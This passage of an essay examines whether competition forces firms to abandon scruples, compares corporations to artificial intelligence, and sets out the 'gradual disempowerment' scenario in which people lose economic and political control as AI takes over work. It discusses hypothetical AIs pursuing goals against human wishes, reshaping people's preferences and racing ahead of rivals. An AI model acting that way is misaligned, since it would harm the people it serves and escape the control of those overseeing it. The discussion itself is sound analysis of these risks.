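Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which would be unlikely if competition quickly removed every firm that wasted money. In a 2011 survey, "What Determines Productivity?", the economist Chad Syverson reported that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. These gaps tend to last for years. Official figures from the U.S. Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics also show wide differences within industries.

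Acting on many scruples adds little to a firm's costs compared with productivity gaps of this size. Suppose wages make up 25 percent of a factory's costs. Raising them by 10 percent adds 2.5 percent to the total. A factory that needs only half as much labor, material and machinery per shirt as its weakest rival can easily afford that. If firms as inefficient as that rival can survive for years, firms that spend moderately more to treat people decently should be able to survive too.

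However, some of the measured gap is not real slack. Statisticians usually measure output by its sales value, so a wasteful plant can look productive if it charges high prices, and data errors make the gaps look wider. Not every firm can draw on an industry's slack, either. The weakest factory may be surviving only because it pays low wages, and it gets no help from a rival being twice as efficient.

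Selection does operate. Syverson's survey also reports that less productive plants are more likely to close. But survival depends on profit, and productivity is only one source of profit. Loyal customers, a good location or a patent can also keep a firm in business, and the profit from any of these can cover the cost of its owner's principles.

Weak selection can still matter if it continues for long enough. Suppose scrupulous and unscrupulous firms start with equal shares of a market, and the scrupulous firms' sales grow 1 percentage point a year more slowly. After about 70 years, they will have half the sales of their rivals. But people keep founding companies, and some founders have scruples, whereas Alexander's rats have no source of new artists. If enough founders have scruples, the scrupulous firms' share of the market will settle at some level above zero.

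### Is the competition intense enough?

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) argues that people who despair after reading Alexander are treating the whole world as if it were close to perfect competition. Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's examples and finds that things usually turn out better than these readers fear. Poison doesn't keep getting into the coffee, most employers pay more than the minimum wage, and most people caught in a Malthusian trap still have a life outside work.

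José Luis Ricón, the blogger behind Nintil, goes further and says that perfect competition doesn't exist. Rivals often find ways to stop competing. In early 2000, many PayPal employees were working 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com, until the two companies agreed to merge on equal terms. But the merger ended the race by removing a competitor, and antitrust law exists partly to restrict such mergers.

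Ricón also suspects that the sweatshop isn't a trap. He says real sweatshop owners don't seem to care very much about their workers, so low wages may simply reflect what the owners want. This is possible, but the remaining owners would look just as indifferent if those who cared had already gone out of business. A better test is whether owners would support a rule that bound everyone. The Staffordshire potters asked for one, which suggests that at least some of them would have treated children better if their competitors had been required to do the same.

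His more general reply is that people care about each other, and that people who are 95 percent selfish can avoid many of the traps that entirely selfish people would fall into. Dewatripont and Tirole's model supports this for firms with comfortable profits, where a little concern for others has an effect however stiff the competition. Close to the break-even point, though, the average level of concern stops mattering, because the least scrupulous firm sets the standard for the others. Ricón also finds it reassuring that companies can learn, but the same ability lets a company copy a rival's profitable vice in a month, so the vice can spread before the virtuous firms fail.

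Alexander could accept most of these objections, since his claim covers only "sufficiently intense" competition. But that qualification makes the claim much weaker. If "sufficiently intense" means intense enough to drive out everyone with scruples, the claim is true by definition, and its importance depends on how many industries it describes. The Indonesian study and the productivity gaps both suggest that many firms in today's markets have room to keep some values that cost them money, but that small firms with thin margins have much less.

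Alexander's other defense is that technology will eventually use up this slack. No study of present-day firms can refute this forecast, but the record so far doesn't show competition steadily tightening. The economists Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that average markups at American firms rose from 21 percent over marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Other economists dispute the size of the increase, and some of the markup pays for fixed costs, such as research. Still, one would not expect markups to rise if competition were squeezing firms toward subsistence.

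AI shopping assistants could change this, and El and Zou expect more people to use them. An assistant that can compare every shirt on sale in a few seconds would make it harder for any factory to charge more than its rivals, shrinking the profits that now pay for scruples. It might also find out how each factory treats its workers, which few shoppers have time to do, and buy from the decent ones if the shopper cares. In Dewatripont and Tirole's terms, the first change pushes firms toward the point where they can no longer afford to act on their owners' values, and the second gives their customers' values more influence.

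## Are corporations a kind of artificial intelligence?

Alexander argues that competition among firms can push a market toward profit whatever the owners want. The science fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang make a different claim, that a single corporation already behaves like the artificial intelligences people fear. Either claim could be true without the other. A monopolist might pursue profit single-mindedly even without rivals, and competition might push decent firms to act in ways their owners don't want.

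### Old, slow AIs

Stross gave an early version of the idea in "Invaders from Mars", a blog post from December 2010. He described corporations as hive organisms made up of workers who join and leave, and who put the organism's goals ahead of their own while they belong to it. Those goals are growth, profit and avoiding pain, such as lawsuits or a falling share price. Because he thought governments increasingly catered to these organisms, he suggested that humanity was living in the aftermath of an alien invasion.

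The economist Paul Krugman replied that individuals often loot corporations for their own ends. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief of the energy company Enron, made at least $30 million from partnerships he ran that did business with Enron, which went bankrupt in 2001. Krugman's point counts against seeing a corporation as a single-minded machine like a paperclip maximizer, though looting doesn't make a company treat outsiders any better.

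Stross returned to the idea in a 2017 talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, *Dude, you broke the future!* He called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began letting people register a company as a separate legal person for a fee. Corporations are artificial, they have goals, and they can replace almost any employee, including a chief executive who damages the business. He also granted part of Krugman's point, saying that corporations accommodate the desires of whoever is in charge.

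According to Stross, each company has an overt goal, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance. All companies also share an implicit goal of generating revenue, because a company without money goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. He borrows the term "instrumental convergence" from AI theory, where it means that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as money and survival.

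But needing money is different from wanting as much of it as possible. A paperclip maximizer wants paperclips for their own sake and never has enough. Stross compares making money to breathing, and an animal with enough air doesn't try to get more. A brewery that needed money only to brew could stop seeking more once it had covered its costs. It would become a maximizer only if shareholders insisted on more or competition left it no room to settle for less, and companies face these pressures to different degrees.

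His main example is the car industry. He admits that it isn't a pure paperclip maximizer by itself, but he thinks it starts to look like one together with oil companies, road builders and insurers. Car accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. The industry has also helped reshape the world around it through jaywalking laws and suburbs that are hard to live in without a car.

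The same example shows that people can steer such a system. Turn signals were optional in the 1930s, seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s, and cars had no crumple zones in the 1970s. Stross credits regulation for making cars safer, but he thinks it often fails, either because regulators come from the industry they oversee or because technology changes faster than they can respond. For example, the European Union's rule requiring websites to warn users about cookies arrived in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track users.

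The example also involves more than a single firm. Insurers pay for crashes, so they want fewer of them, and American insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars. A group of industries with partly opposed interests is closer to Alexander's market than to a machine with one goal.

### The strawberry picker

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries. As it redesigns itself to pick more, it concludes that the best method is to destroy civilization and cover the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine could be so clever and yet never step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. He calls this ability insight. Then he realized that corporations lack it too. The people who run them may have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them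 for using it, and it pushes them to let the market decide what "good" means.

Chiang concludes that Silicon Valley's fear of AI is a kind of projection, in which executives who tried to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors assume that a superintelligence would do the same. Chiang himself worries about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, whose dominance he considers profoundly anticompetitive. Alexander's complaint is nearly the reverse, since his sweatshop owner has too many competitors.

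Chiang wants companies to develop insight and rethink how they practice capitalism, without abandoning it. This fits poorly with his diagnosis that capitalism doesn't reward executives for insight. If he is right, encouraging insight will achieve little unless something else, such as regulation, changes the rewards.

Alexander likes the comparison but disagrees with how Chiang uses it. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he agrees that corporations and superintelligences are both optimization processes that would ignore most of what people value. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge. Similarly, a strawberry-picking AI might understand that nobody wanted the earth covered in strawberries and cover it anyway, because its goal is strawberries.

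Alexander objects to treating the resemblance as evidence that the danger from AI isn't real. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but that doesn't prove nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. He also gives little weight to the charge of projection, because anyone can make it about anything. Hollywood celebrities speak out about global warming, and Hollywood's own scandals aren't evidence about the climate. The worry about AI also didn't begin in Silicon Valley. Alexander traces it to Bostrom, at Oxford, and to Yudkowsky.

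Several of his readers commented that he had missed Chiang's point. They took Chiang to be saying that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons tech billionaires think AI is dangerous, which implies nothing about whether AI is safe. Chiang's later remarks support this reading. According to NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he told Klein that most anxiety about technology is really anxiety about how capitalism will use it.

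But the 2017 essay does make both arguments. Chiang writes that the doomsayers' fears don't reflect a real threat. His reasons include that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play Go, wouldn't help a robot scramble eggs. This claim about technology is true or false regardless of how corporations behave. Alexander's reply is effective against this part of the essay but doesn't weaken its criticism of corporations.

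### What a corporation cannot do

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, compares corporations with superintelligent AI, ability by ability. Corporations far outperform individuals at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But corporations do little better than individuals at work that has to be done by a single mind. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go could have done little more than pick its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet.

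According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. This would explain why companies are often less shrewd than their smartest employees, and why an outsider can often see a better way for a company to reach its goals.

A company with a hundred thousand employees can work on many problems at once, but it can't think through one problem a hundred thousand times faster than one person could. Companies also seldom improve the way they think. Very few, for example, run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. An AI might rewrite its own algorithms, but a company can't redesign its employees' brains.

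A corporation also has to deal with rivals, governments and a public that can think as fast as it can, but an AI might not have to. If one project is two months ahead of the next and its AI thinks far faster than people do, those two months could be enough to leave everyone else behind.

Finally, a corporation's people have interests of their own, which can restrain it. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get most of the benefit, while the people who arranged it would risk prison. Even a tobacco company, which Arbital cites as an example of psychopathic conduct, consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. This restraint protects insiders much better than outsiders, though. Cigarette makers disputed the evidence on lung cancer for decades, and most of the people who died were their customers. A corporation can therefore be badly misaligned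 even though it is slower, weaker and less united than a superintelligence.

### Replacing the people

Most of those limits exist because corporations are made up of people. Alexander predicted in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) that capitalism would eventually leave people behind. His *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes how this might happen inside one company.

A hypothetical company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then an algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, software replaces the chief executive, and an automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated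 companies. Each change could increase profit, and each uncouples the company's moneymaking from a purpose that some person used to bring to it.

Alexander illustrates how an economy might run without human customers by imagining one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever, filling the universe with steel and robots that nobody wants. He also gives reasons to doubt this scenario. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and nobody has a motive to pay for a closed loop. Every chain of ownership should also end with human shareholders.

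The remaining possibility is an accident, in which each layer of companies serves the layer below it slightly wrongly and the errors add up. If every layer preserved 99 percent of what the one below wanted, and the losses compounded, about 37 percent would survive a hundred layers. Alexander didn't expect the future to look like this, but only because he thought a superintelligence would probably take off in a laboratory before an economy could form around it.

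### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, cite Alexander's essay and develop a broader argument, in which people lose control of their civilization without any AI having to seize it. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
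3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may chase the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The damage spreads from one system to another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which lets them automate more.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

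Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the second step, which is the least familiar, with a consumer buying coffee. She can get it reliably because she has money, and she has money mainly because her work is useful to someone. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI does the work, the money stops going mainly to workers, and unless something replaces their wages, businesses will have less and less reason to please them.

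Companies could bring this about without wanting to, since those that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that don't. The sweatshop owner faces the same problem, but with much less money at stake. Suppose pay is 60 percent of a firm's costs, and AI can do the same work for a tenth of the price. A rival that switches to AI will cut its total costs by 54 percent. Many firms have enough slack to pay their workers somewhat more than they must, but very few could survive against a rival whose costs are less than half their own.

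People might also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, considers teams of people and AIs whose work no longer reflects the values that people would have expressed working alone. If these teams are more efficient and outcompete others, important work will drift away from human values even though people still nominally do it.

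Labor's share of national income is one obvious figure to watch. Kulveit and colleagues put the American share at around 60 percent for over a century. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for nonfarm businesses, it fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent in 2016. The decline preceded modern language models, and economists have attributed it to foreign trade, weaker competition and the way statisticians count the income of the self-employed. A fall in labor's share is therefore weak evidence of displacement by AI unless other evidence rules out these causes.

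A falling labor share doesn't have to mean falling pay, either. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Labor's share of GDP goes to zero, but wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If total pay stayed at $60 while output grew from $100 to $6,000, labor's share would drop from 60 percent to 1 percent. Workers would be no poorer, but they would matter much less to the economy. Labor's share also doesn't measure who owns the machines, and the main reply to the argument starts with that question.

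### Owners, taxpayers and voters

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages and asks where the money will go instead. By default, people own the machines and so receive the income, which AIs can invest for them. If AIs earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson thinks the more likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power. He guesses that everyone losing power even with aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

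This reply is convincing for humanity as a whole but not for most people. According to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of American households own about 2.5 percent of household wealth. If all income came from capital and were distributed in proportion to wealth, they would receive about 2.5 percent of it. If they receive 15 percent today, the economy would have to grow sixfold just to restore their current income.

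The owners might not keep their property, either. Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that if the law lets AIs own capital, they will be the best investors and end up with all of it. Kulveit points out in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) that a property right is often a row in a database that has value only while a state enforces it. Economists who assume property is secure are therefore also assuming something about who will hold power. Losing property is also worse for someone who lives on dividends and can't work, because she has no wages to fall back on.

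Kulveit adds that people may lose control of their own preferences. Parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants, often just by pointing out consequences, and far more capable AIs may be able to change what adults want in a similar way. An economy could then satisfy every customer's preferences while also shaping what those preferences are.

Taxation has a similar weakness. If governments tax AI companies and hand out the money, people depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or other natural wealth and can ignore their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens (the small units of text that language models process), makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. But it claims that most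 citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. Saudis and Omanis are well off by world standards, though they can't vote their rulers out.

Norway also has a lot of oil, and it is still a democracy. It was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969, so the order of events may matter more than the source of the money. That is encouraging for countries that are already democracies, and it is a reason to settle the rules before the AI revenue arrives.

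People would also keep their votes, but these might protect them less if machines staffed the army, the police and the tax office. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies treat them fairly generously, partly because they turn out at elections. Those democracies still rely on human staff to carry out orders, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that such people can refuse, which limits what any government can do. If a defeated president had an automated army, the election result would stand only if the machines followed someone else's orders.

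Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario shows a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that all its feedback loops make matters worse. He thinks that people who expect to lose their livelihoods organize, and that the expectation alone could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Davidson sees the slow pace as an advantage, because people could watch the problem develop and use AI to help solve it.

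Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect it to weaken as companies spend their growing wealth on politics and as countries that hold back fall behind. Timing matters because workers won shorter hours and better pay partly by going on strike, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers.
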